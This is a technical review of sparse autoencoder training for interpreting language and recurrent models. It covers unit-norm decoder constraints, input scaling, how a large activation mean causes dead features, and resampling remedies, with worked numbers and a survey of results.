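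Young's dictionary has fewer features than dimensions because a recurrent state is so large. An expansion factor of 16 for one head of Qwen3.5-0.8B would require 262,144 features. A flat SAE of that width would have about 8.6 billion weights for one head in one layer, ten times as many as the language model has. With rank-1 atoms and the bilinear encoder, each feature needs 512 weights and the total is about 134 million. Restricting the form of the features may therefore be the only practical way to give a recurrent state an overcomplete dictionary.

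### An SAE that narrows

Some models called sparse autoencoders have fewer latents than input dimensions. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Sunku Mohan et al., ICML 2026) trains one on Mamba-130M. Its encoder maps the 768 activation dimensions to 460, applies a ReLU, and maps the result to 230, giving an expansion factor of 0.3. The paper describes the SAE as a low-rank projection that summarizes the main variation in the activations, "rather than learning a large monosemantic dictionary".

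Compressing Mamba's 768 dimensions into 230 works against the usual purpose of an SAE. If Mamba stores more concepts than it has dimensions, those concepts already interfere with each other, and compression makes the overlap worse. Later steps can't recover what the compression discards.

The paper learns an overcomplete dictionary of 512 atoms on the 230 compressed values, a ratio of about 2.2. Each atom is a direction in the compressed space, and the decoder maps it back to the activation. The decoder mirrors the encoder, so it presumably includes a ReLU. If so, an atom's effect on the activation depends on which other atoms are active. Unlike an ordinary SAE feature, it then has no single direction that one could add to the residual stream.

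For unmodified Mamba, 96 of the 512 atoms (18.75%) were active. This figure isn't comparable to the dead-feature rates of other SAEs, because it counts atoms with a value above 0.1 in a second dictionary trained on the output of the first network, and the paper doesn't say over how many tokens.

The paper's main practical result is an improvement in benchmark scores from amplifying parts of Mamba's activations. These parts were chosen without the SAE, based on how much they varied and how much accuracy fell when they were set to zero. The improvement is therefore evidence that these activations matter to the model, but not that the compressed features are meaningful.

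## Why decoder directions are held at unit length

Each feature adds its value times its decoder direction to the reconstruction, so doubling the direction's length and halving the value leaves the reconstruction unchanged. With a plain ReLU, halving the feature's encoder weights and encoder bias halves its value on every input. The reconstruction error therefore doesn't determine the lengths of the decoder directions, and most SAE recipes fix them all at 1.

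### How an L1 penalty rewards long directions

The ambiguity is a serious problem when the loss includes an L1 penalty. The penalty is proportional to the feature values, so doubling a direction and halving its value gives the same reconstruction at half the penalty. Take again a single feature that is present with strength 3, with $\lambda = 0.8$, but let its decoder direction have length $c$. Training now minimizes

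$$(3 - c f)^2 + 0.8 f$$

The best value satisfies $c f = 3 - 0.4/c$, where $c f$ is the feature's contribution to the reconstruction:

| Length $c$ | Value $f$ | Contribution $cf$ | Penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.08 | 2.24 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 1.12 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 0.296 | 2.96 | 0.237 | 0.238 |

The loss keeps falling as the direction gets longer, so without a constraint the lengths would grow for as long as training continued. A longer direction reduces shrinkage, bringing the contribution closer to the correct value of 3, but it also weakens the penalty that keeps the code sparse. The penalty turns a feature off when its strength is below $\lambda/(2c)$, so a direction of length $c$ has the same effect as dividing $\lambda$ by $c$. The cutoff is 0.4 at length 1 and only 0.04 at length 10, so the faint traces that other concepts leave on a feature would start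 to count as activity. Fixing the length at 1 prevents this, and any other fixed length would work with a different $\lambda$.

The constraint dates from the first SAEs on language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) decomposed the feed-forward activations of a one-layer Transformer and defined every feature direction as a unit vector. Cunningham and colleagues normalized their feature vectors to stop training from lowering the sparsity penalty by lengthening them. Their SAE already limited this problem by using the same matrix for the encoder and decoder, so lengthening a direction also increased the feature's value. Only a more negative bias could offset that increase, and only for a feature that fires at nearly the same strength every time.

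### Enforcing the constraint during training

Gao and colleagues follow Bricken and colleagues in using two operations. Before each update, they remove the part of the gradient $g$ that is parallel to the decoder direction $d$:

$$g_\perp = g - (g \cdot d)\,d$$

For a decoder direction $d = (0.6, 0.8)$ and gradient $g = (1, 0)$, the dot product is 0.6. Subtracting $0.6d$ from $g$ leaves $(0.64, -0.48)$, which is perpendicular to $d$. After the update, the training procedure divides the direction by its length.

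Dividing each direction by its length would be enough to keep it at length 1. Gao and colleagues explain the projection only as accounting for an interaction with Adam, the optimizer they use. The likely reason is that shrinkage in an L1 SAE leaves an error along a feature's own direction almost every time the feature fires. In the first row of the table this error is 0.4, so the decoder gradient has a parallel part of size $2 \times 2.6 \times 0.4 = 2.08$, which always pushes towards a longer direction. Renormalizing cancels the lengthening, but Adam also divides each step by the square root of a running average of past squared gradients. A large parallel part would inflate that average and so shrink the steps that turn the direction.

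Projection alone isn't enough either. A step perpendicular to a vector makes it slightly longer, because the new vector is the hypotenuse of a right triangle. A step of 0.1 takes the length from 1 to about 1.005, and these increases accumulate. Adam also rescales each coordinate separately, so its steps are not exactly perpendicular even when the gradient is. On the first step, it divides each coordinate of the gradient by its own size, which turns $(0.64, -0.48)$ into $(1, -1)$ times the learning rate. The dot product of $(1, -1)$ with $d$ is $-0.2$, so this step also changes the length.

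### Leaving the lengths free

The April issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) dropped the constraint and changed the penalty instead:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\|d_i\|$$

The penalty now weights each value $f_i$ by the length of its direction $d_i$. Doubling $d_i$ and halving $f_i$ leaves the penalty unchanged, so lengthening a direction no longer reduces it. In the example above, the best contribution is 2.6 at every length.

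Anthropic believed this was the most important change to its training since *Towards Monosemanticity*. With large dictionaries, the earlier setup often had a higher loss, many dead features or many nearly identical ones, while the new setup worked with several million features. However, Anthropic had also changed several other things and had not tested each separately, so the evidence for this change is mainly the researchers' judgement. Gao and colleagues also used the weighted penalty for the L1 SAEs on GPT-4 that they compared with TopK.

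The size of a feature's value means little on its own when decoder directions can have any length, so Anthropic converts the trained SAE into an equivalent one with unit directions. The conversion divides each feature's decoder direction by its length and multiplies the feature's encoder weights and bias by the same length. The feature's value becomes $f_i\|d_i\|$, and the reconstruction stays the same. Anyone comparing activation strengths between published SAEs should check whether this conversion has already been applied.

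Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) kept the free lengths in a later recipe for JumpReLU SAEs. Its main sparsity penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_i \tanh(4 f_i\,\|d_i\|)$$

which is close to $\lambda$ for any clearly active feature and therefore nearly counts the active features. Without the factor $\|d_i\|$, long directions with tiny values would make this penalty almost vanish as well. The penalty that Anthropic replaced, from Rajamanoharan and colleagues, doesn't have this weakness because it counts active features exactly, and a count doesn't depend on how large the values are. Converting a JumpReLU SAE to unit directions also requires multiplying each feature's threshold by the old length, a step missing from the formulas in the 2025 post.

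### What the constraint does under TopK

TopK has no sparsity penalty to lower, so this reason for the constraint doesn't apply. Gao and colleagues call normalizing the decoder directions optional for TopK SAEs. They tested it on GPT-2 small with about 131,000 features and $k = 32$, found that it slightly lowered the reconstruction error, and used it in all their experiments.

The lengths still matter to TopK because it compares pre-activations between features. In the earlier example with six features and $k = 2$, features 1 and 4 fired with pre-activations of 2.0 and 1.5, while feature 5 missed out with 0.9. If the length of feature 4's decoder direction is doubled and its encoder weights are halved, its pre-activation drops to 0.75. Feature 5 then fires in its place, although feature 4 would have contributed as much as before. Under TopK, rescaling is harmless only when all features are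 rescaled by the same factor.

When decoder directions have unit length, a feature's value equals the length of the vector it adds to the reconstruction. TopK therefore keeps the $k$ largest contributions, as intended. After training, BatchTopK uses a single threshold for all features, which makes sense only if equal values represent contributions of equal length. Unit length also makes edits to the model comparable across features, since adding five times any feature's direction to the residual stream moves it by a distance of 5.

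The constraint may also make training more stable. If a direction grows from length 1 to length 4, the matching encoder weights shrink to a quarter of their former size. Adam's steps are roughly the same size whatever the scale of the gradient, so each step then changes those weights four times as much in relative terms. Fixing the decoder lengths prevents such imbalances from building up. This could explain the small improvement Gao and colleagues saw, though they don't give a cause. The improvement is too small to suggest that a TopK SAE would fail without the constraint.

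Later TopK recipes have mostly kept the unit-length constraint. In June 2024, Anthropic compared Gated SAEs with free decoder lengths to TopK SAEs with fixed ones. The two performed about equally well, but they also used different sparsity rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* also uses unit directions with TopK. No published test appears to compare fixed and free lengths on a recurrent or hybrid model. But the argument about comparing pre-activations doesn't depend on where the activations come from, so unit directions are the sensible default there as well.

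### Scaling the inputs

The activations also have an arbitrary scale, which differs between layers and models. Suppose the activations in layer B are ten times as large as those in layer A. A feature of strength 3 in layer A's SAE then corresponds to one of strength 30 in layer B's. An L1 penalty with $\lambda = 0.8$ subtracts 0.4 from both, which is 13% of the smaller value but only 1.3% of the larger. Layer B's SAE would need $\lambda = 8$ to get the same sparsity.

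Anthropic's remedy is to multiply the whole dataset by a single constant

$$s = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{E\,\|x\|}$$

so that the average length of a vector becomes $\sqrt{d}$. A vector of $d$ numbers that each have a typical size of 1 has length $\sqrt{d}$, so this keeps the typical coordinate near 1 for models of any width. For Qwen3.5-2B, with 2,048 dimensions, the target length is about 45. If the vectors at some layer had an average length of 180, one would multiply them by 0.25. The stated goal was for the same $\lambda$ to mean the same thing for Transformers of different sizes, and Anthropic recommended $\lambda = 5$ as a default on that basis. The 2025 recipe needs the scaling even more, because it also fixes the 4 inside the tanh, a starting threshold of about 1.1 and the width of the window used to train the thresholds, and all three depend on the size of the activations.

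The scale of the inputs matters less for TopK. With unit directions, larger inputs produce proportionally larger feature values with the same encoder weights, and only the biases have to grow. Since Adam's steps have a roughly fixed size, a bias ten times as large takes about ten times as many steps to reach. Gao and colleagues note that the learning rate for $b$ should therefore grow with the norm of the input vectors, but their SAEs tolerated a very wide range of rates with little effect on quality. They did normalize their inputs, and in a sweep over layers and positions within layers of GPT-2 small, the best learning rate varied by less than a factor of two. This suggests one learning rate can work for a whole model, at least for a small Transformer.

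Gao and colleagues scaled each vector to length 1 separately, which differs from using one constant when a few vectors are much longer than the rest. In GPT-2 small, the first token of a passage had a residual vector more than ten times as long as those of other tokens at most layers. If one token in 64 has a vector 20 times as long as the others, it raises the average length by 30%, so a single constant makes the ordinary vectors too short. That vector also accounts for 86% of the total squared length, so the squared error mostly reflects how well the SAE reconstructs that one token. Scaling each vector separately gives every token equal weight but discards the information in the lengths. For a hybrid model, checking the distribution of lengths first would help in choosing between the two methods.

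Neither method removes a large average activation, which unit-length features can reproduce only by firing strongly.

An SAE trained on scaled inputs gives wrong results on raw activations. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope* stores the scaling constant $s$ with each of its 64 SAEs, and a user multiplies the activation by $s$ before encoding and divides the reconstruction by $s$ afterwards. For a TopK SAE, one can instead divide both biases by $s$ once and leave the weight matrices alone. This divides every feature value by $s$, so the same features fire. BatchTopK and JumpReLU thresholds must also be divided by $s$.

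### Matrix-shaped features

The rank-1 atoms that Young uses for recurrent states have the form $v_i w_i^\top$, and here scale can move in two ways. As before, one can double the atom and halve its value. One can also double $v_i$ and halve $w_i$, which leaves the atom itself unchanged:

$$(2 v_i)\left(\tfrac{1}{2} w_i\right)^\top = v_i w_i^\top$$

Fixing the atom's overall size, $\|v_i\|\,\|w_i\|$, would remove only the first freedom, because $v_i$ could still have length 100 and $w_i$ length 0.01. The reconstruction would be no worse, but a training step that barely changes $v_i$ could replace $w_i$ entirely.

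Young holds $v_i$ and $w_i$ at length 1 each, which removes both freedoms. The atom's value then equals the overall size of the matrix it adds, so one can compare it directly with the size of the model's own write. Young renormalizes every 100 steps rather than after every step. At the peak learning rate of 0.0003, a vector of 128 numbers moves by at most about 0.0034 per step, which would add up to about a third of its length over 100 steps if every step went in the same direction. The real drift is probably much smaller. The preprint's training settings don't include a gradient projection.

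With the bilinear encoder, which computes $p_i^\top S_t\, r_i$, Young also holds $p_i$ and $r_i$ at length 1. An ordinary encoder can use larger weights to compensate for a direction slightly different from the decoder's, but this one can't. If $p_i$ has a cosine of 0.9 with $v_i$, and $r_i$ has a cosine of 0.9 with $w_i$, an atom present with strength 1 gets a value of only 0.81, so shrinkage occurs even without an L1 penalty. A learned scale for each feature would fix this, and Young's parameter count does include one extra number per feature, but Young doesn't say what it is.

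Young centers the states but lists no input scaling, which weakens the preprint's argument that undertraining did not cause the failed replacement test on Qwen3.5-4B. Young based this argument on squared error, which was $5.6 \times 10^{-6}$ for that model's SAE, about a quarter of the $2.2 \times 10^{-5}$ for the one on Qwen3.5-0.8B. If the larger model's states had entries half as large as the smaller model's, an SAE of the same quality would show the same gap, so the comparison can rule out undertraining only if each error is divided by the variance of that model's states.

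## Dead features and how the activation mean causes them

A large average activation can also leave most dictionary features unable to fire even before training begins. Simon and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with identical settings on a range of models. By the end of training, almost no features were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, a protein structure prediction model. They traced the difference to the average activation and derived a formula for the share of features that start out dead. Almost none of their evidence comes from recurrent models.

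### Counting dead features

A feature counts as dead if it has not fired over a set number of tokens, so the number of dead features depends on the window chosen. Gao and colleagues used 10 million tokens, a figure they took from earlier work at Anthropic. Simon and colleagues used 256,000 examples during training, about 62 training steps at their batch size, and 100,000 held-out examples for the final count. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) used 5 million activation vectors.

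*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) also uses a window of 10 million activations and counts no feature as dead until training has covered that many, even if most features could never have fired.

Some definitions use a frequency instead. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) describes SAEs with 1,024 features on a small Mamba model, and calls a feature dead if it fires on fewer than one activation in a million. But each SAE was trained on only 50,000 activations. A feature that fired on one of them would have a frequency of one in 50,000, so in practice only features that never fired counted as dead.

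Wide dictionaries need long windows because a rare feature can look dead in a short one. With 16 million features and $k = 32$, the average feature fires once every 500,000 tokens. Such a feature has an 82% chance of never firing in 100,000 tokens, but should fire about 20 times in 10 million. Simon and colleagues used dictionaries with 8,192 features and $k = 64$, so the average feature fires once every 128 tokens and a window of 100,000 is ample. They also checked that the number of dead features levels off at about 100,000 examples.

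A feature's firings also tend to cluster. A feature for Welsh might fire hundreds of times in one document and never in the next thousand. A sample of 100,000 tokens contains only about 100 passages of 1,024 tokens, and an uncommon subject may not come up in any of them. The kind of text matters too. In the Qwen3.5-4B dictionary, 39% of the features did not fire on a few prompts about code and reasoning, although nearly all were alive.

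### What a dead feature costs

An inactive feature gets no gradient from the squared error, so a dead feature can revive only if something else changes, such as the SAE's bias or the weights of the features that compete with it.

If 70% of a dictionary of 32,000 features is dead, about 9,600 are usable. For activations of 2,048 numbers, the expansion factor falls from about 16 to less than 5. With fewer live features, each may represent several concepts, which is the problem the SAE was supposed to solve. Gao and colleagues found that dead features also made the reconstruction substantially worse.

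Dead features don't save any computation, because the encoder still calculates every pre-activation. In an SAE for Qwen3.5-27B, each dead feature wastes 10,240 weights.

### A constant shift and a varying signal

At the start of training the biases are usually zero, so the pre-activation of feature $i$ is $w_i \cdot x$, where $w_i$ is the feature's row of the encoder. With $\mu$ for the average activation, it splits into two parts:

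$$z_i = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

The shift, $w_i \cdot \mu$, is the same for every token, while the signal, $w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$, depends on the token and averages to zero. If the shift is much larger than the signal, the feature behaves the same way whatever the text contains.

Simon and colleagues give an example in which one coordinate of the activation is about 1,000 on every token, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A feature with a weight of 0.01 on the large coordinate gets a shift of $+10$. The rest of its pre-activation has a standard deviation of about 1, so the total is positive on every token. A feature with a weight of $-0.01$ gets a shift of $-10$ and is never positive. Only features whose weight on that coordinate is close to zero are positive on some tokens and not on others.

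Large shifts kill features in two ways. In *death by ReLU*, the shift is so negative that no token's signal can raise the pre-activation above zero. In *death by TopK*, the pre-activation is sometimes positive but never among the $k$ largest, because features with larger shifts fill the top $k$ on every token.

### Deriving the death rate

Let $\sigma$ be the vector that holds the standard deviation of each coordinate across tokens. Outlier severity is the ratio

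$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}$$

The derivation assumes that each encoder row starts as a random unit vector. In $d$ dimensions, its dot product with any fixed vector $v$ is approximately normal, with mean zero and standard deviation $\|v\|/\sqrt{d}$. The shifts of different features therefore have a standard deviation of $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{d}$. The squared length of $x - \mu$ averages $\|\sigma\|^2$, so the signals have a standard deviation of about $\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$. The shifts therefore spread about $\gamma = \|\mu\|/\|\sigma\|$ times as widely as the signals.

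The dimension $d$ cancels, so $\gamma$ means the same thing for small and large models. $\gamma$ also doesn't depend on whether the mean is concentrated in one coordinate, since one coordinate with a mean of 1,000 gives about the same $\|\mu\|$ as ten coordinates with means of 316 each.

Next, one needs to know how large a signal can get. Let $\Phi(a)$ be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $a$. Over $N$ tokens, the signal exceeds $C$ standard deviations about once if

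$$C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$$

For $N = 100{,}000$ this gives $C = 4.26$. A feature dies by ReLU if its shift is more than $C$ signal standard deviations below zero, which is $C/\gamma$ standard deviations of the shifts. The share of features with such a shift is

$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi(-C/\gamma)$$

Under TopK, a feature has to reach the $k$ largest pre-activations on at least one token. When $\gamma$ is large, the features with the $k$ largest shifts win on nearly every token, so the others have to beat a nearly fixed bar. The bar is the shift that only $k$ of the $n$ features exceed, which lies $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/n)$ standard deviations above zero. A feature dies if its shift falls short of the bar by more than its signal can ever make up:

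$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi(t_k - C/\gamma)$$

### The numbers at $\gamma = 5$

With $k = 64$ and $n = 8{,}192$, $t_k = 2.42$. In units where the signals have a standard deviation of 1, $\gamma = 5$ gives the shifts a standard deviation of 5. The largest signal over 100,000 tokens is about 4.26, so a feature with a shift below $-4.26$ never becomes positive. About 20% of features have such a shift, which is at least 0.85 standard deviations below the mean. To be in the top 64, a feature's activation must exceed $2.42 \times 5 = 12.1$, so its shift must be above about $12.1 - 4.26 = 7.8$ for it to be selected even once. Only 6% of features have a shift that large, and the other 94% are dead before the first training step.

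The 94% of features that are dead include the 20% that are never positive, because a feature that is never positive can't be among the $k$ largest. Of the 8,192 features, about 1,600 are never positive, 6,100 are positive on some tokens but never among the $k$ largest, and 480 are alive. With a plain ReLU instead of TopK, 20% would never fire and, by symmetry, another 20% would fire on every token, making them about as useless as the dead ones.

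| $\gamma$ | Never positive | Never among the top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 61% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 10 | 34% | 98% |
| 20 | 42% | 99% |

As $\gamma$ grows, the share of features that ReLU kills approaches 50%, since half of the random directions point away from the mean activation. The share that TopK kills approaches $1 - k/n$, or 99.2% here, when the same 64 features fire on every token.

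The TopK formula is an approximation that becomes accurate above a $\gamma$ of about 3. Below that, its prediction is probably too low, because the signals also spread out the pre-activations and raise the TopK threshold by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + 1/\gamma^2}$. Correcting for this changes little at $\gamma = 5$, but it raises the prediction from 61% to 72% at $\gamma = 2$ and from 3% to about 20% at $\gamma = 1$.

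The formula also depends on the window, through $C$. Extending the window from 100,000 to 10 million tokens raises $C$ to 5.2, which lowers the predicted share of features that die because of TopK from 61% to 43% at $\gamma = 2$, but only from 94% to 92% at $\gamma = 5$.

### Why a wider dictionary has more dead features

Widening the dictionary at a fixed $k$ raises the bar, because the winners are now the best 64 out of a larger number. Death by ReLU doesn't change, since it involves no competition. For $k = 64$ and $\gamma = 5$, the formula gives:

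| Width $n$ | $t_k$ | Dead by TopK | Features alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1.86 | 84% | 320 |
| 8,192 | 2.42 | 94% | 480 |
| 32,768 | 2.89 | 98% | 690 |
| 131,072 | 3.30 | 99.3% | 950 |

A dictionary 64 times as wide starts with only three times as many live features. A larger $k$ helps by lowering the activation a feature needs to be in the top $k$. With the 32,768 features of the Qwen team's SAEs for Qwen3.5-2B, a $\gamma$ of 2 would give 80% dead features at $k = 50$ and 73% at $k = 100$. *Qwen-Scope* reports negligible numbers of dead features, but these are from the end of training with an auxiliary loss, so they don't show that $\gamma$ is low in those models.

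Results on a weather model fit the same pattern. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, SAEs with a lower $k$ took much longer to reduce their number of dead features, particularly when the dictionary was large.

### The survey of 454 layers

Simon and colleagues first tested the formula on synthetic activations with one large coordinate, varying $\gamma$ from about 1 to 50. The number of dead features rose with $\gamma$ at every step. The relationship was the same whether they raised the average or reduced the spread, and for every width and $k$ they tried.

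They then measured $\gamma$ and the share of features dead at initialization in 454 combinations of model and layer. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and death was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK. They had fitted nothing to the data, so these correlations strongly support the account. However, the 454 combinations are not fully independent, because they come from 19 models and neighbouring layers of a model have similar residual streams.

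In real activations, some tokens have much longer vectors than others, which inflates $\|\sigma\|$ and makes $\gamma$ look too small. These differences in length can't affect which features TopK selects before training, because multiplying a token's vector by a constant multiplies all its pre-activations equally. Simon and colleagues therefore normalized every token's vector before computing $\gamma$, which raised it by up to 17 times on the vision model DINOv3-7B. Without normalization, the correlation between $\gamma$ and feature death within that model was $-0.61$, whereas the theory predicts a positive correlation.

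The share of dead features differed widely between kinds of model. At a middle layer, Simon and colleagues could train an SAE with no dead features on every language model they tried. On many protein and vision models, even the best configuration left most features dead. The share also varied between layers of the same model. On the protein model ESM3, more than 80% of features were dead in early layers and fewer than 20% in later ones.

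The good results on language models describe the end of training. At initialization many of their features were dead too, as these figures for single layers show:

| Model | Kind | Layer | Dead at initialization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | language | 2 | 3.6% |
| Pythia-410M | language | 18 | 10.3% |
| GPT-2 | language | 11 | 32.7% |
| ModernBERT | language | 5 | 67.5% |
| DINOv3-7B | vision | 1 | 74.6% |
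| ESM3 | protein | 1 | 98.9% |
| AlphaFold3 | protein | Pairformer | 99.0% |

Most features that die because TopK excludes them revive during training. Those that die because ReLU zeroes them revive only once the SAE's bias has learned the average activation, which is slow when the average is large. Initializing the bias to the average removes the shift that the average causes.

### Heavy tails and other limits

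The formula assumes that each feature's signal follows a normal distribution. Some activations have heavier tails, so the largest signal is well above 4.26 standard deviations, and features that the formula counts as dead sometimes fire. At layer 29 of ESM3, Simon and colleagues found a typical maximum of 8 standard deviations over 100,000 tokens. At $\gamma = 5$, using 8 instead of 4.26 lowers the predicted share of dead features from 20% to 5% for ReLU and from 94% to 79% for TopK.

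In some layers of the protein models ESM3 and ESM2-650M, this effect made the observed share of features killed by ReLU 5 to 15 percentage points lower than predicted. Simon and colleagues recommend checking the excess kurtosis of each coordinate, which measures how heavy its tails are. If the excess kurtosis is below about 0.3, the ReLU formula is a close approximation. Otherwise, the formula gives an upper bound.

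The derivation also assumes that all features have equally strong signals, which fails if the activations vary along only a few directions. Features aligned with those directions then have much stronger signals, and TopK selects them every time. In the first layers of ESM3, DINOv3-7B and two other models, between 20% and 26% of features were dead at initialization even after Simon and colleagues had subtracted the activation mean. In Evo 1, the only hybrid they tested, 73% were dead.

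Features can also die during training for reasons unrelated to $\gamma$. A very high learning rate or a strong sparsity penalty can push them permanently below zero. Simon and colleagues trained a ReLU SAE for an image generator that started with no dead features, but a large L1 penalty left about 80% of its features dead.

Dead features are also a problem on some language models. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that about 20% of features are dead in standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 features, in experiments on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B.

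The results in *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) are the hardest to explain by the activation mean. Naihin and Stambler trained BatchTopK SAEs on Qwen3-8B, an ordinary Transformer, using an auxiliary loss and initializing the bias to a robust estimate of the mean. At layer 18, no features were dead after 500 million tokens. At layer 27, 77% were dead with about 16,000 features and 89% with three times as many. Some of their experiments used 50 million tokens or fewer, so short training may be part of the explanation.

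The bias had already removed most of the shift, so $\gamma$ can't account for these numbers. Naihin and Stambler attribute them to the length of the activation vectors. Under BatchTopK, long vectors take a disproportionate share of a batch's active-feature slots, so features that respond to length crowd out features that respond to content.

### What researchers have measured in recurrent and hybrid models

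Of the 454 combinations, 215 come from eight models run on protein data, 121 from five vision models, 87 from five language models and 31 from Evo 1. The survey includes no Mamba, RWKV or Gated DeltaNet models. The derivation does not depend on the architecture, so it should hold for the residual streams of these models too, but there appears to be no published measurement of $\gamma$ for them.

Researchers have measured other kinds of outlier in these models, mostly in work on quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits, or on attention. Pierro and Abreu (2024), in *Mamba-PTQ*, looked for coordinates in Mamba-130M whose largest absolute value lay more than six standard deviations from the layer's average. They found these outliers in the inputs to the three largest linear layers of the Mamba block, where they made up less than 1% of coordinates. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy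 by 12.6% on average.

A coordinate can reach a large maximum by staying near a large constant, which would raise $\|\mu\|$ and therefore $\gamma$, or by varying widely around zero, which would raise $\|\sigma\|$ and lower $\gamma$. The maximum doesn't distinguish the two, so Pierro and Abreu's result shows only that Mamba has unusual coordinates. The same limitation applies to *Jamba* (2024), which describes a hybrid of Mamba and attention layers. Large activation values inside the Mamba layers of its largest model caused sudden jumps in the training loss, which the developers fixed by normalizing the internal activations.

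*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of hybrids. Massive activations are single values, often on the first token of a text, that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual. In hybrids, Su and colleagues found that these values peak in the layer just before each attention layer. This happened with five kinds of recurrent layer, including Gated DeltaNet, and in 12 public models from the Qwen3.5, Kimi Linear, Nemotron-H and Zamba2 families. When attention layers are close together, the values stay high between them. In Gated DeltaNet hybrids, setting the first token's four largest values to zero before every attention layer cut average accuracy on ten tasks from 52% to 29%.

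Hybrids may have larger spikes than comparable Transformers. In a small pilot, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) found an average largest value of 98 in a hybrid with three recurrent layers per attention layer, compared with 75 in a plain Transformer.

Such spikes differ from the outliers that $\gamma$ measures. Suppose a coordinate equals $m$ on a fraction $p$ of tokens and zero otherwise. Its mean is $pm$ and its standard deviation is $m\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the ratio of mean to standard deviation is $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. For a spike on the first token of every 1,024-token passage, this ratio is about 0.03, however large $m$ is. A spike therefore adds far more to $\|\sigma\|$ than to $\|\mu\|$, and would lower $\gamma$ if one computed it without first normalizing each token. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) also found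 that the two are separate in practice. Two LLaMA2 models had 10 and 25 coordinates that were large on many tokens, and none of these had massive activations.

Counts of dead features in recurrent and hybrid models don't fill the gap either. Published SAEs on the residual stream of Qwen3.5 models mostly ended with few dead features, which could mean that $\gamma$ is low or that training revived them. Young reports 32% dead features on Gated DeltaNet's recurrent state with the bilinear encoder and 80% with a flat SAE over a sweep of 720 runs, although most of the runs in the preprint's appendices had more. Young had already subtracted the average state, so a constant shift can't be the cause. A more likely explanation is that the state varies mainly along one direction.

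Measuring $\gamma$ for a hybrid would take little work and no SAE training. It requires running the model on about 100,000 tokens, normalizing each activation vector, and computing the mean and standard deviation of every coordinate. For Qwen3.5-2B, this would give 24 values of $\gamma$, one per layer.

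## Resampling, auxiliary losses and centering

A feature that never fires gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so ordinary training can't repair it directly. Some remedies overwrite the feature's weights or add a second loss that produces a gradient for it. Others change the SAE's initial weights so that fewer features start out dead. Researchers have tested almost all of these remedies on Transformers or synthetic data, and a remedy that works on one model may fail on another with a larger activation mean.

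### Resampling

Bricken and colleagues introduced resampling in 2023 for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, which they trained for a million steps of 8,192 activations each. The procedure is:

1. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find every feature that has not fired in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 100 million activations.
2. Compute the SAE's loss on 819,200 randomly chosen inputs.
3. Give each input a probability proportional to the square of its loss, and draw one input for every dead feature.
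4. Scale the drawn input to length 1 and make it the feature's new decoder direction.
5. Make the same input the feature's encoder row, scaled to a fifth of the average length of the live features' rows, and set the feature's encoder bias to zero.
6. Reset the Adam optimizer's stored values for every weight and bias that changed.

Squaring the loss in step 3 favours the inputs that the SAE reconstructs worst. For three inputs with losses of 1, 2 and 3, it changes the chances of being picked from 17%, 33% and 50% to 7%, 29% and 64%. The short encoder row in step 5 makes the new feature fire weakly, and only on inputs like the one it copies, which limits the disturbance to features that already work. Step 6 is included because Adam scales each update using running averages of a weight's past gradients, and the old averages come from the weights that were replaced.

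Resampling lowered the total loss and produced more features that looked interpretable. It did better than leaving dead features alone or giving them fresh random weights. But the loss jumped after each reset, and resetting too often made training diverge. Bricken and colleagues say they ran no rigorous ablations of their training changes. All four resets fall in the first tenth of training, so a feature that dies later stays dead.

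The procedure suits ReLU SAEs better than TopK ones. A ReLU feature fires whenever its pre-activation is positive, however weak, but a TopK feature whose encoder row has a fifth of the usual length may still fall outside the $k$ largest pre-activations on most tokens and die again.

A large activation mean causes a further problem, because the copied input contains the mean. Two unrelated inputs then have a cosine similarity of about $\gamma^2/(1+\gamma^2)$, where $\gamma$ is the outlier severity. At $\gamma = 5$ this is 0.96, so features copied from different inputs would point in nearly the same direction. Subtracting the mean from each input before copying it would avoid this.

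### Features that are almost dead

Neel Nanda repeated the experiment on another one-layer Transformer in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, training an SAE with 16,384 features on 2 billion tokens. Nanda used a simpler reset that gave new random weights every 120 million tokens to any feature that fired on fewer than one token in 100,000.

No feature in Nanda's SAE was completely dead, but about 60% fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. In the main SAE that Bricken and colleagues analyzed, 4% of features were dead and 7% were in this rare group. Nanda thought his simpler reset might explain the difference but wasn't sure. His SAE also had a bug that let its decoder vectors change length.

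The rare features were hard to interpret and nearly useless for reconstruction. Removing them lowered the loss recovered only from 92% to 91%. Their encoder rows were almost identical, and 97.5% of them had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the group's average. On one input, 95% of the group fired at once.

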